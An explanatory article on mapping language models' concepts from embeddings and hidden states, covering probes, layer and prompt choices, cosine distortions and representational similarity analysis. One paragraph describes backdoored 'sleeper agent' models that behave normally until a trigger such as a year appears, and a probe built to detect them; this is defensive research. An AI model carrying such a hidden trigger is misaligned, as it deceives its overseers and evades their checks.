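# Mapping AI models' concepts from their internal representations, and testing whether the maps reflect what the models compute

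## What a concept map of a model is and what it can be taken to show

A concept map of a language model arranges concepts, such as animals, months or moral terms, by the distances, directions or shapes among the vectors (lists of numbers) that represent them inside the model. Training produces only numbers, so anyone who wants to know how a model organises its concepts has to examine the numbers.

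*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, defines a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that one can identify across contexts. By this definition, a concept need not have a natural human description. Most maps still start from concepts with ordinary names, since those are the ones people can check.

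### From text to a probability for the next token

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network introduced in 2017. A program first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model contains a table, the embedding matrix, with one row of numbers for each token in its vocabulary. Each row is that token's embedding. An embedding is 4,096 numbers long in Meta's Llama 3 and 12,288 in OpenAI's GPT-3, according to Quanta Magazine's *How ‘Embeddings’ Encode What Words Mean — Sort Of*. At this stage, "bank" has the same embedding in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans.

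The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, several dozen in a typical model. At every token position each layer produces a new vector of the same length, called a hidden state. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, present this as a running sum, which researchers call the residual stream. Leaving aside some rescaling, a layer adds to the vector it receives:

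new hidden state = old hidden state + output of the attention heads + output of the MLP layer

Attention heads move information between positions. At each position in these models, a head assigns weights that sum to 1 to that position and all earlier ones, then adds the weighted sum of their transformed states to the current state. In "the river bank", a head can therefore carry information from "river" into the state at "bank", but not the other way.

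An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer works on each position separately. It multiplies the state by a matrix to get a much longer vector, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to the original length. Several studies link these layers to retrieving stored facts.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state at the final position by one more matrix, which gives a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. A program picks the next token according to these probabilities and appends it to the text, and the process repeats.

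A concept has no single vector in a model. The word "dog" has one embedding but a different hidden state at every layer and in every sentence, so a map depends on the layer and the prompt from which the researcher takes the vectors.

### A small map and the history behind it

Suppose a model used vectors two numbers long, and that "dog" was (4, 3), "cat" (3, 4) and "chair" (4, −3). The cosine similarity of two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, and equals 1 when they point the same way. It is 0.96 for dog and cat, 0.28 for dog and chair, and 0 for cat and chair. These three figures are a concept map, with the two animals close together and the chair farther from both. Rotating all three vectors by the same angle would leave the map unchanged. Quanta Magazine points out that the coordinates of an embedding refer only to one another, unlike latitude and longitude.

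The usual reason for linking closeness among such vectors to meaning is distributional semantics, the idea that words with similar meanings appear in similar contexts. *What company do words keep?* (Brunila and LaViolette, 2022) revisits the two linguists usually cited for this idea, Zellig Harris and J.R. Firth. Harris observed in 1954 that "oculist" and "eye-doctor" occur in almost the same environments, while those of "oculist" and "lawyer" overlap only in part. Firth supplied the slogan in 1957, "You shall know a word by the company it keeps". Firth counted the social situation as part of that company but Harris did not, and later models mostly followed Harris.

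Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, traces the geometry to the psychologist Charles Osgood, who in the 1950s placed concepts such as "dictator" in a space by having people rate them on scales like kind–cruel. Osgood found that three dimensions (good–bad, strong–weak, active–passive) accounted for most of the variation in the ratings. Later methods computed the positions from word counts in large bodies of text, and then with neural networks. The best known of these is word2vec, which learns vectors that help predict nearby words. Mikolov and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, showed that if you take the vector for "King", subtract "Man" and add "Woman", the nearest word is "Queen". In the follow-up, *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013), "Madrid" minus "Spain" plus "France"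 is closest to "Paris". Examples like these suggested that directions in the space, as well as distances, carry information. But word2vec has one fixed vector per word, so both senses of "bank" get the same vector, whereas a transformer's hidden states can distinguish them.

In a separate tradition, the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors proposed that people represent concepts in conceptual spaces, whose axes are qualities such as temperature, weight, pitch or hue. In Gärdenfors (2004), *Conceptual Spaces as a Framework for Knowledge Representation*, the closer two objects are in the space, the more similar they are. For example, the taste of a walnut is closer to that of a hazelnut than to that of popcorn. A concept is a region of the space, normally a convex one, meaning that anything between two reds is also red. On this theory, closeness also guides inference, so someone who learns that cats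 are prone to kidney trouble in old age will more readily expect it of dogs than of elephants.

Douven and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Similarity-based reasoning in conceptual spaces*. They analysed data from 58 students, who each arranged the names of twenty mammals on a screen, with similar animals close together. Each student then rated thirty inferences of the form "suppose cats have property M4; how strongly does it follow that zebras have it?" The property was a meaningless code, so the students could reason only from the animals. Rated strength fell exponentially with the distance between the animals on the student's own map, on average as 80 × exp(−2.65 × distance), where strength runs from 0 to 100 and the screen has sides of length 1. The median R², a measure of fit on which 1 is perfect, was 0.85. A map of a person's concepts can therefore be used to predict that person's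 reasoning, at least when they have little besides similarity to reason from.

Some evidence suggests that language models contain such spaces. *Cabbage Sweeter than Cake?* (2023) cites work in which models' vectors for colour terms had the same structure as the space of perceived colour. Whether a model's map also predicts its reasoning, as a student's map does, is a separate question, and the answer depends on what exactly one claims the map shows.

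### Four claims

Someone who presents a map of a model may be claiming any of four things, each of which needs more evidence than the one before:

1. The vectors have this structure.
2. An observer can read this information from the vectors.
3. The structure predicts the model's answers.
4. The model computes with the structure.

Measurement settles the claim about structure. Either the cosines come out at 0.96 and 0.28 or they do not.

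Researchers train a probe, a small model that predicts a property from hidden states, to show that the vectors hold readable information about that property. For example, they might collect the hidden states for a thousand nouns, label each noun as animal or not, and fit the formula g(Wh + b), where h is the hidden state, W and b are numbers learned from the labelled examples, and g turns the result into a prediction. If the probe then correctly sorts nouns it wasn't trained on, the vectors contain information that separates animals from other things. Researchers prefer simple probes because a powerful one may compute the property itself instead of reading it from the vectors. To check for this, they can train the same probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy on those from its accuracy on the real ones.

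Even a simple probe may detect a different property from the one it was meant to find. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) warns that a probe for grammatical category may only be recognising individual words. Yetman (2025), *Representation in large language models*, describes a clearer case. Levinstein and Herrmann used probes that told true statements from false ones in the hidden states of a LLaMA model, with accuracies between 72 and 97 per cent. When they tried the probes on negated versions of the statements, accuracy fell sharply, in some cases to below chance. The probes had detected something that correlated with truth in the original statements but did not reliably do so in the negated ones. A probe's failure to find a property is also inconclusive, since a different probe might have found it.

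A map's predictive validity is how well it predicts the model's answers on tasks that were not used to build it. The evidence for it is usually a correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two sets of figures rise and fall together. For example, researchers might correlate the distances between pairs of animals on the map with the model's ratings of inferences from one animal to the other. A strong correlation does not show that the distances cause the answers. "Cat" and "dog" may share so many contexts in the training text that their vectors lie close together and the model answers similarly about them, even if the distance does not affect the answers.

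To show that the model computes with the structure, researchers need to change a hidden state while the model runs and see whether the answer changes as predicted. The standard example is Othello-GPT, a small language model trained on the moves of the board game Othello. Nanda and colleagues, whose experiment Yetman describes, first used a linear probe to read whether each square was "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the hidden states. They then added a vector to the hidden states to flip one square from "yours" to "mine", and the model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. If the predictions had not changed, the result would have been harder to interpret, because the network may produce the same answer by a second route when one is blocked.

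### Readable but unused

Yetman gives an example of information that an observer can read but the user doesn't use. A street map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets and about the ink available at the factory that printed it. A chemist could recover the information about the ink from the paper, but a person walking with the map relies only on the information about the streets. They would make the same turns if the printer had used a different ink of the same colour.

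The same gap can occur inside a model, even at its last step. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a small example. The correct answer Z is either 0 or 1, and the final hidden state contains Z exactly. The model gives answer 0 a score of 0 and answer 1 a score of Z − 2. Answer 1 therefore scores −2 when Z is 0 and −1 when Z is 1, so the model always answers 0. Yet an observer can always recover Z from answer 1's score.

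Real models do something similar. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared probes with the models' own answers in six open-weight models, each before and after the training that turns it into an assistant. On whether a statement was true, including statements with a negation, probes were right all or nearly all of the time in every model. Several models answered poorly before assistant training, and the training fixed this. On whether a human or an AI had written a German text, probes again did well, but the models' answers were poor and often ranked the texts the wrong way round. Here assistant training made the answers worse on average. The authorship result suggests that a model can use information incorrectly rather than leave it unused, since answers that are reliably backwards must depend on something related to the truth. In Yetman's street map example, a walker who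 lines the map up wrongly with the compass gets lost because of the map.

Philosophers make the same distinction in their accounts of representation. According to Yetman, Harding holds that a pattern of activity represents a property only if it carries information about the property and the system uses that information for the task. Machine-learning papers often use the term more loosely. *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you* (2026), for instance, uses "represented" to mean only that a linear classifier can recover the information from the hidden states. The paper rightly states this definition, but a reader who sees the word in a title or abstract may well think it means that the model uses the information.

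### Why the difference matters

People already draw large conclusions from the insides of models. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) draws on probing results, including those from Othello-GPT, to ask whether language models represent the world. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) looks for signs of understanding in internal mechanisms. A concept map alone does not show what a model values, though it can easily be read that way. If "lying" sits next to "wrong" on the map, the model is not necessarily disposed against lying. It could place the two words together because people so often write about them together, and still produce a lie when a prompt calls for one. Barez and colleagues list evaluating alignment or safety among the inappropriate uses of probing results.

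For some purposes, it is enough that information is readable from a model's hidden states, whether or not the model computes with the direction used to read it. An alarm, for example, only has to sort inputs. Barez and colleagues also describe an experiment in which MacDiarmid and colleagues built an alarm for "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger, such as the year 2024, appears in the prompt. The researchers took the average hidden state for prompts in which the assistant answers "yes" to a question like "Are you doing something dangerous?" and subtracted the average for "no". This gave them a direction, and they used a hidden state's dot product with it as the alarm score. In over 99 per cent of comparisons between a triggered input and an ordinary one, the triggered input had the higher score. A low score is much weaker evidence than a high one, because the model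 may have a harmful policy in a form that this particular probe cannot read.

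## Choosing the concepts and extracting their vectors

Before measuring distances, a researcher has to choose the concepts, the place in the model to read their vectors from, and the text to put around each word. Different choices can give different maps of the same model.

### The concept list

Many studies take their list of concepts from THINGS, a database for research on how people recognise objects. To build it, Hebart, Dickter and colleagues (2019) started from about 40,000 English words and two-word expressions with concreteness ratings from 1 to 5. They kept the 8,671 nouns rated at least 4 and screened these by hand, which left 3,397. They then matched each noun to its meanings in WordNet, a database that groups words by sense, so that "bat" became two concepts, the animal and the sports equipment. Finally, they showed online workers a photograph of each candidate and dropped those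 that the workers didn't name as expected. This left 1,854 concepts.

The procedure suits a picture database, but it excludes many concepts. The concreteness cut-off removed the abstract ones, and the hand screening then removed people in roles ("doctor"), relatives ("father"), places ("garden"), celestial bodies ("moon"), actions, times of day, and things people hear rather than see, such as music. A map built from THINGS can therefore show whether a model separates tools from vegetables, but not where it puts "promise" or "unfair".

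Two studies that both use THINGS may also cover different concepts, even if they use almost the same number. *Consistency Without Alignment* (2026) required every concept to have a match in a database of word associations and excluded words with two senses. This left 1,118 nouns, with a bias towards natural kinds that the paper measures. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2024) dropped small and overlapping categories and kept 1,112 concepts in 18 categories.

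WordNet itself is much larger. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) extends its analysis from THINGS to 21,402 WordNet concepts. WordNet also records relations, for example that a dog is a kind of animal, so it is useful for testing whether a map reflects a hierarchy. But much less of WordNet is usable if every word has to be a single token in the model's vocabulary. In *Exploring the Small World of Word Embeddings*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) began with 40,943 WordNet senses. After keeping only first senses and words in Llama 2's vocabulary, they had 464 "kind of" pairs and 22 "part of" pairs.

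Another option is to take the most frequent words. *From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) used 5,000 frequent English nouns. Such a list includes abstract nouns, but no verbs, adjectives or rare words. *Where meaning lives* (Tikhomirova and Wulff, 2026) used 9,966 words that people have rated on many scales. About four in ten of these are verbs or adjectives.

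The older resources contain few abstract concepts, partly because of the methods psychologists use. *Consensus Paper* points out that much research on how people produce words relies on naming pictures, and words like "truth" or "merit" have no obvious picture. Another common method is to give people a category and ask them to name its members. *Category production norms for 117 concrete and abstract categories* counts only 15 abstract categories among the 56 in the classic set of this type. According to *Multi-dimensional sensorimotor grounding of concrete and abstract categories*, the newer set has 50 abstract categories, including emotions, personal qualities and statistical terms. It is a good place to start for mapping more than objects.

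Researchers can also write their own list. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, carefully chose 40 concepts spread evenly from abstract to concrete for one of their tests. A careless list can produce a finding that comes from the choice of words rather than from the model. Liu and colleagues made groups of ten words and found that the furniture words were the least closely connected. They suggest this is because "chair" can also mean a person. But their furniture group also contains "computer", "house" and "room", which would spread the group out on any sensible map.

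### Input embeddings and output vectors

Input embeddings are the easiest vectors to extract, because each token has exactly one and no prompt is needed. In *Aligned at the Start*, Khatir, Kabra and Reddy (2024) looked for groups of tokens in the input embeddings of Albert, T5 and Llama 3. They linked each token to its k nearest neighbours, with stronger links to closer ones. They then used an algorithm to divide this network into communities with many links inside them and few between them.

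The number of communities depends heavily on k. Albert's 30,000 tokens form 8 communities when k is 100, 133 when k is 75, and 8,626 when k is 6. At k = 75, Albert has separate communities for personal names and place names, some specific to one country. Khatir and colleagues checked these communities against outside databases and found an average precision of 0.81, so roughly four in five members belonged in their community.

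Numbers are also roughly in order. For each number, the researchers checked whether it was among the three nearest neighbours of both the number before it and the number after it. This was true of 89 per cent of the numbers from 0 to 100 and 96 per cent of the years from 1816 to 2021, but only 71 per cent of the numbers from 300 to 400. A good deal of structure is therefore present before the model processes any context.

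Khatir and colleagues also tested whether the groups affect the models' behaviour. They replaced the embeddings of Indian and Pakistani names with random vectors drawn from around the group's average. On a test of ethnic bias, where higher scores mean less bias, four models' scores rose from 0.24–0.28 to 0.72–0.76. But every later layer depends on the input embeddings, so almost any change to them could alter the answers. The experiment shows that the names' vectors affect the answers, but not whether the models use the grouping.

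Both studies also asked whether larger models have better-organised embeddings. Khatir and colleagues measured how many of a token's three nearest neighbours two models have in common. The smallest T5 model shares 61 per cent with the largest, and the figure rises steadily with size to 79 per cent for the second largest. Albert shows the same trend. Llama 3 does not, since the 1-billion-parameter version shares 57 per cent with the 70-billion version and the 3-billion version shares 56. The researchers infer that concepts improve in quality with size, but resemblance to the largest model is a weak measure of quality.

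Liu and colleagues compared the 7-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. They joined the most similar pairs of tokens until the whole vocabulary formed one connected network, which required 0.2 per cent of all possible pairs. In both versions, no two tokens are more than six steps apart. Two tokens that share a neighbour are themselves neighbours 33 per cent of the time in the smaller model and 22 per cent in the larger, compared with 0.3 per cent in a random network. A network with such short paths and tight clusters is called a "small world".

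The researchers conclude that the larger model has longer and richer paths between concepts. This holds for most of their word groups and WordNet relations, but across the whole vocabulary the larger model's paths are slightly shorter on average, at 3.35 steps against 3.39. The effect of size therefore depends on the words chosen, and with only two models it is hard to conclude much more.

Input embeddings merge the senses of words like "bank". Another drawback for mapping concepts is that each vector represents a token, which may be only part of a word. Llama 2 has one vector for the word "man" and another for the "man" at the end of "policeman", and many longer words have no vector of their own.

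The matrix that produces the model's final scores also holds one vector per token, called the output or unembedding vector. Two tokens with nearly equal output vectors will get nearly equal scores after any prompt. Output vectors are therefore closely tied to the model's answers, but they describe words as candidates for the next token, which may differ from describing what the words mean. Some models, such as the smallest Ministral 3, use the same vectors for input and output. Others, such as the Pythia models, have separate ones, so a map of the input vectors may not hold for the output vectors.

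### Hidden states: which layer and position

Researchers who map hidden states often use the last layer by default. Tikhomirova and Wulff tested this choice on ten models by training probes at every layer to predict 58 properties of words, such as frequency, concreteness and emotional tone. They scored each probe by its R² minus the R² of the same kind of probe trained on shuffled values.

The final layer was never the best one for reading any property in any model. In the five models that predict the next token, the best layer was in the last fifth of the layers in fewer than 1 per cent of cases. A plausible reason is that late layers are preparing the next token, which makes information about the current word harder to read. Frequency was easiest to read in early layers, and concreteness and emotional tone in later ones, so no single layer suits every map. The layer from which a probe best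 predicts human ratings may also differ from the layer whose map best predicts the model's answers.

The vector also depends on which token's state is used. In most current models, information flows only forwards through the text, so if a model splits "policeman" into "police" and "man", the state at "police" cannot reflect the ending. Tikhomirova and Wulff, Hu and colleagues, and Schiekiera and colleagues all average the states over the pieces of a split word, which includes these incomplete states. Using only the last piece avoids this, but the resulting vector may reflect the ending more than the rest of the word.

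### The text around the word

Tikhomirova and Wulff compared three ways of presenting a word: alone, in the question "What is the meaning of the word [word]?", and in 50 sentences from the web, whose hidden states they averaged. Both kinds of context gave higher probe scores than the word alone for all 58 properties, with a median gain of 0.112. Averaging over sentences did slightly better than the question, but they doubt that the gain justifies 50 runs per word instead of one. Changing the method affected the results about as much as changing the model.

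The text also affects which layer is best. Schiekiera and colleagues tried four kinds of text. They found that the map best matched the model's own similarity judgements about 30 per cent of the way through the layers with prompts that focus on the word, but about 72 per cent of the way through when they averaged over sentences. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* instead leaves out the word and gives the model a definition to complete.

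Averaging a word's vectors over sentences removes the quirks of each sentence, but it can also blend the word's different senses. Haket and Daniels (2025), in *BERT's Conceptual Cartography*, examined how widely the vectors for different uses of the same word spread, for 24 words. They gave BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions, every use of each word in 1,251 recorded British conversations, with 40 tokens of context on either side. They then clustered the resulting last-layer vectors.

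The vectors for "duty" formed five clusters: being on or off duty, taxes on goods, obligations, the phrase "call of duty", and "heavy duty". A map of moral concepts needs only the obligations, but an average over random sentences would also include the other uses, such as customs charges and the video game's title. The direction along which the vectors varied most accounted for only 6 per cent of their variation, so the uses of "duty" do not lie along one line.

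The clusters did not always match the senses, though. "Planet" formed four clusters, but Haket and Daniels found six uses when they read the conversations, including "saving the planet" and "from another planet". "Marriage" formed nine clusters, of which only those for same-sex marriage and the opera *The Marriage of Figaro* were clearly distinct. Reading a sample of the sentences before averaging them, and keeping only those with the intended sense, is therefore worthwhile.

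Even when a word keeps one sense, its surroundings move its vector. This would not matter if a prompt moved every concept by the same amount in the same direction, since the distances between them would stay the same. Hu and colleagues tested whether it does, using 23 models from six families, none of which had been through assistant training. They put about 1,000 words into a neutral prompt, "Thinking of the following concept: [word].", and into five others that drew attention to the word's category, sensory properties, typical situations, emotional associations or related world knowledge. For each word w and prompt p, they calculated the displacement:

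displacement(w, p) = hidden state of w in prompt p − hidden state of w in the neutral prompt

The displacements varied a lot in both size and direction. Across models and layers, the main direction of variation accounted for only 7 to 15 per cent of the total. In the four models for which the paper gives correlations, words with many close neighbours in word2vec tended to move less (correlations of −0.22 to −0.32), and the displacements of concrete words deviated less from the average direction than those of abstract words (−0.21 to −0.41). These correlations are modest, but they suggest that maps of abstract concepts depend more on the prompt than maps of concrete ones, which is a problem because few studies include abstract concepts.

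The displacements are also partly predictable from one model to another. Hu and colleagues used the pattern of similarities among displacements in Qwen2.5-7B to predict how held-out words would move in three models from other families. The predictions were clearly better than chance for both size and direction. So when two prompts give different maps, each may accurately describe how the model arranges the concepts in that context, and averaging them won't necessarily reveal a single true map. A prompt can even impose its own arrangement, for example by stating a new order for the items.

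### Closed models

Outsiders cannot read the hidden states of closed models such as GPT or Claude, so they often use a text-embedding model instead, which turns a piece of text into a single vector for uses such as search. *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items* (2026) uses embeddings of questionnaire items to reproduce structures that psychologists had found through large surveys. Human data can confirm that result because it is a claim about people. But a map made by embedding a list of moral terms shows how the embedding model arranges them, not how a chatbot does, even if the same company makes both models.

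Results from Schiekiera and colleagues suggest that a map of a closed model can be far off when it is built from a stand-in. They correlated the similarities between nouns in each of eight open models with those from other sources. The correlation averaged 0.11 with BERT, 0.20 with FastText (a successor to word2vec), and 0.74 with the combined hidden states of the other seven models. BERT and FastText are old, and newer text-embedding models may do better, but an open model of the same general type as the closed one looks like a more promising stand-in. Its map would still be a guess about the closed model that can't be checked directly.

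A researcher can also ask the closed model for ratings and draw the map from those. *Vector Ontologies as an LLM world view extraction method* (Rothenfusser and Blando, 2025) asked GPT-4o-mini to place 50 music genres on eight scales that Spotify uses for songs, such as energy, danceability and tempo. Each scale had six steps, giving about 1.7 million possible positions. The paper asked about every genre with 47 different phrasings, such as "Play me jazz songs" and "I'm feeling jazz".

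The model's answers were fairly consistent. It gave an average of 12.5 different positions per genre across the 47 phrasings, and the average distance from a genre's centre was 0.156, compared with 0.765 for positions chosen at random. The answers agreed less closely with Spotify's data than with each other. The model's centre for a genre was on average 0.46 from the centre of that genre's songs on Spotify, compared with 0.66 when the researchers paired genres at random.

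This is better described as a map of the model's answers than as its internal picture of music. Rothenfusser and Blando present it as the latter, though they concede that the method is "very indirect". They supplied the eight scales, so the experiment can't show whether the model organises music by energy and tempo when nobody mentions them. Consistent answers don't settle this, since a model could produce them using quite different internal structures.

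Ratings obtained by prompting also may not be good in every domain. *To Words and Beyond* (2026) found that models' ratings of how memorable words and sentences are did not correlate with human data, although training on a few hundred examples usually aligned them with the human data. Ratings are useful evidence about a closed model's behaviour, and a researcher can test whether they predict its other answers, but ratings cannot show which vectors produced those answers.

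### What to report

For someone else to be able to reproduce a map, its author needs to state:

- the exact model and version, and whether it has had assistant training;
- the full concept list, the intended sense of each word, and every filter, with the number of concepts it removed;
- whether the vectors are input embeddings, output vectors or hidden states, and for hidden states, which layers and how the author numbers them (in Schiekiera and colleagues' numbering, layer 0 is the input embeddings, which they leave out);
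- the exact wording of the prompt, or the source, number and selection of the sentences;
- the token position, and how the author combined the pieces of split words;
- any later processing, such as subtracting the average vector;
- for ratings, the wording of every question, the number of repeats, the sampling settings and the treatment of unusable answers.

*Consistency Without Alignment* shows how thoroughly a paper can document its concept list. It reports that ignoring capital letters when matching words would have added nine concepts, but that this wasn't done because two of the nine entries in the word-association data were personal names. Schiekiera and colleagues published their code and all their behavioural data, so others can change one choice at a time and check whether the map stays similar.

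## Turning vectors into distances and comparing two maps

A researcher with one vector per concept still has to choose how to measure the distance between vectors. This choice can change which concepts count as close.

### Cosine similarity and Euclidean distance

Most maps use one of two measures:

cosine similarity(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

Euclidean distance(x, y) = ‖x − y‖

Here x · y is the dot product, the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖x‖ is the length of x, the square root of x · x.

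Cosine similarity depends only on direction. In an example from *Directional Statistics on Circles and Spheres* (2026), making a vector five times longer leaves its cosine with another vector at 0.8. Ignoring length is useful when length is irrelevant, but it discards any information that length carries, such as confidence. Euclidean distance depends on both length and direction, so two vectors that point the same way can be far apart. If every vector has length 1, the squared Euclidean distance equals 2 × (1 − cosine), so the two measures rank a concept's neighbours in the same order.

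Some evidence favours cosine for language models, but only in late layers. *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (Haim and McNamee, 2026) compared hidden states from different Wikipedia passages in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. In roughly the last third of the layers, states separated by a smaller angle led to more similar next-token predictions. Euclidean distance had no stable relation to the predictions when the tokens differed. In early layers, the angle had no stable relation to them either, so using cosine to map those layers needs another justification.

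Word frequency also affects cosines. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (2022) reported that the cosine between two uses of a word with the same meaning was about 0.01 lower for each doubling of the word's frequency. That adds up to about 0.1 for a word a thousand times as common.

### How a shared direction distorts cosines

Suppose a model has these four vectors:

- dog (10, 2, 1)
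- cat (10, 2, −1)
- car (10, −2, 1)
- truck (20, −2, −1)

The second coordinate separates animals from vehicles, and the first is large for everything.

| Pair | Euclidean distance | Raw cosine | Cosine after centring | Cosine without first coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog–cat | 2.0 | 0.981 | 0.82 | 0.6 |
| car–truck | 10.2 | 0.984 | −0.60 | 0.6 |
| dog–car | 4.0 | 0.924 | 0.29 | −0.6 |
| cat–car | 4.5 | 0.905 | 0.11 | −1.0 |
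| dog–truck | 11.0 | 0.946 | −0.90 | −1.0 |
| cat–truck | 10.8 | 0.955 | −0.83 | −0.6 |

By raw cosine, truck is closer to dog than car is, although car shares two coordinates with dog and truck shares none. This happens because the first coordinate contributes 100 to the dot product of dog and car, while the other two together contribute −3. All four vectors therefore point in nearly the same direction. Truck's first coordinate is twice as large as those of the other vectors, so truck lies about 6 degrees from that direction, compared with 13 for the others, which brings it closer to dog.

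The usual remedy is mean-centring, which subtracts the average vector m from every vector:

centred x = x − m

Here m is (12.5, 0, 0). After centring, the cosine with dog is 0.29 for car and −0.90 for truck, which corrects their order. But car is now closer to dog than to truck, because centring removes only the vectors' average, and truck still differs greatly from the rest on the first coordinate. Removing that coordinate groups the two animals together and the two vehicles together.

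Centred cosines also depend on the rest of the concept list. Removing truck from the list changes the average and lowers the cosine of dog and car from 0.29 to −0.76. It is safer to calculate the average from a large, fixed sample of words and to report which sample.

Real models have the same problem, known as anisotropy. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026), the average vector over GPT-2's tokens grows in length from 35 to 379 across the layers. At the last layer, a typical token's vector is only about 0.3 times that far from the average. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) uses two simple checks:

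random-pair cosine = average cosine of many randomly paired vectors

mean-norm ratio = length of the average vector / average length of the vectors

Values near 1 are a warning sign. The four example vectors score 0.95 (averaging over all six pairs) and 0.98. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) reports cosines between 0.86 and 0.99 for random pairs in 21 language models.

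Cosine also depends on the token's position. In most layers of GPT-2, tokens that start a text have an average cosine above 0.99 with one another, compared with 0.62 for tokens elsewhere, according to *All Bark and No Bite* (2021). A word presented alone, without a start-of-text marker, is in that first position.

*Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) tested when a correction helps, using 19 models and seven datasets of labelled sentence pairs. In nine "crowded" models, a single coordinate held more than 1 per cent of the total variance. Removing the ten directions with the most variance from these models raised the average correlation between cosine and the labels from 0.32 to 0.42, while removing ten random directions changed it little. In the other ten models, removing the top directions lowered the correlation by 0.014, because those directions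 held useful information.

Centring can also improve the overall score while making the relevant comparisons worse. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) compared a model's distances among 169 demographic groups with survey data. Centring raised the overall correlation from 0.19 to 0.30, but lowered it within each of the three types of group the researchers tried. They wanted to compare groups of the same type, so they kept the raw vectors.

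Whitening goes further than centring and gives every direction the same variance:

whitened x = C^(−1/2) (x − m)

C is the covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. Whitening stops a few directions from dominating, but it also amplifies directions that are mostly noise. If the number of concepts is at most one more than the number of dimensions, and no concept is an exact mixture of the others, whitening puts every pair at the same distance, so the map no longer shows which concepts are more similar. In the example, all six cosines become −1/3. Hidden states have thousands of dimensions, so a researcher with a few hundred concepts has to estimate C from a much larger set of vectors.

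### When the angles are arbitrary

These corrections assume that training determines the angles between vectors. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) showed in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* that it sometimes doesn't. They studied simple recommender models, which give each user and item a vector and predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of their vectors.

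Suppose two items have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), whose cosine is 0, and a user has the vector (2, 3). The predictions are 5 and −1. Now multiply the second coordinate of every user by 10 and divide the second coordinate of every item by 10. The user becomes (2, 30) and the items become (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1). The predictions are still 5 and −1, but the cosine of the two items is now 0.98.

With one common training objective, every such rescaling fits the data equally well, so the cosines depend on an arbitrary choice. In an extreme case, the cosine between any two different items is 0. Another common objective, which penalises large user vectors and large item vectors separately, gives unique cosines. Steck and colleagues leave open whether these are the best measure of similarity. They prove their results only for linear models, but expect deep networks to have similar or worse problems.

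*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) accepts the result but argues that the training is at fault. If training keeps every item vector at length 1, the rescaling is impossible because it would change those lengths. Normalizing the vectors to length 1 after training doesn't help, because the rescaling has already changed their directions. Many text-embedding models do train on vectors of length 1, so the objection doesn't apply to their cosines.

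Ordinary language models don't train their vectors this way, but the ambiguity can still affect their output vectors. Just before the final matrix, many models multiply each coordinate of the hidden state by a learned constant. Doubling one constant and halving the matching coordinate of every output vector leaves all predictions unchanged but alters the cosines between output vectors. In a model with separate input embeddings, multiplying each coordinate of the output vectors by its constant before mapping them removes this ambiguity.

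### Comparing two maps

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two maps without matching their coordinates. Neuroscientists use it to compare brains with computer models, and Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, provide software for it. The steps are:

1. Choose concepts that appear in both maps.
2. In each map, calculate the similarity of every pair. With n concepts there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs.
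3. Write the two sets of similarities as lists, with the pairs in the same order.
4. Correlate the lists, often with Spearman's correlation, which uses only the rank of each value. It can therefore compare cosines with ratings from 1 to 10.

Suppose people rate the similarity of the four example concepts as follows: dog–cat 9, car–truck 8, dog–car 4, cat–car 3, dog–truck 2 and cat–truck 1. The ranks are:

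| Pair | Ratings | Raw cosine | Centred cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog–cat | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| car–truck | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| dog–car | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| cat–car | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| dog–truck | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| cat–truck | 6 | 3 | 5 |

When there are no ties, Spearman's correlation for p pairs is 1 − 6S / (p(p² − 1)), where S is the sum of the squared differences in rank. For the raw cosines, S is 1 + 1 + 4 + 4 + 1 + 9 = 20, and the correlation with the ratings is 1 − 120/210 = 0.43. For the centred cosines, S is 8 and the correlation is 0.77.

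Nearest-neighbour overlap is a more local measure. For each concept, it takes the k nearest neighbours in each map, counts how many are the same, and divides by k. The overlap is the average of this fraction over all concepts.

With k = 1, the two measures disagree about the example. The ratings pair dog with cat and car with truck. The raw cosines do the same, so their overlap is 1. After centring, car's nearest neighbour is dog instead of truck, and the overlap falls to 0.75. Centring still raises the RSA score because it improves the order of the pairs overall. The reverse can happen when two maps agree on the broad categories but arrange the members of each category differently.

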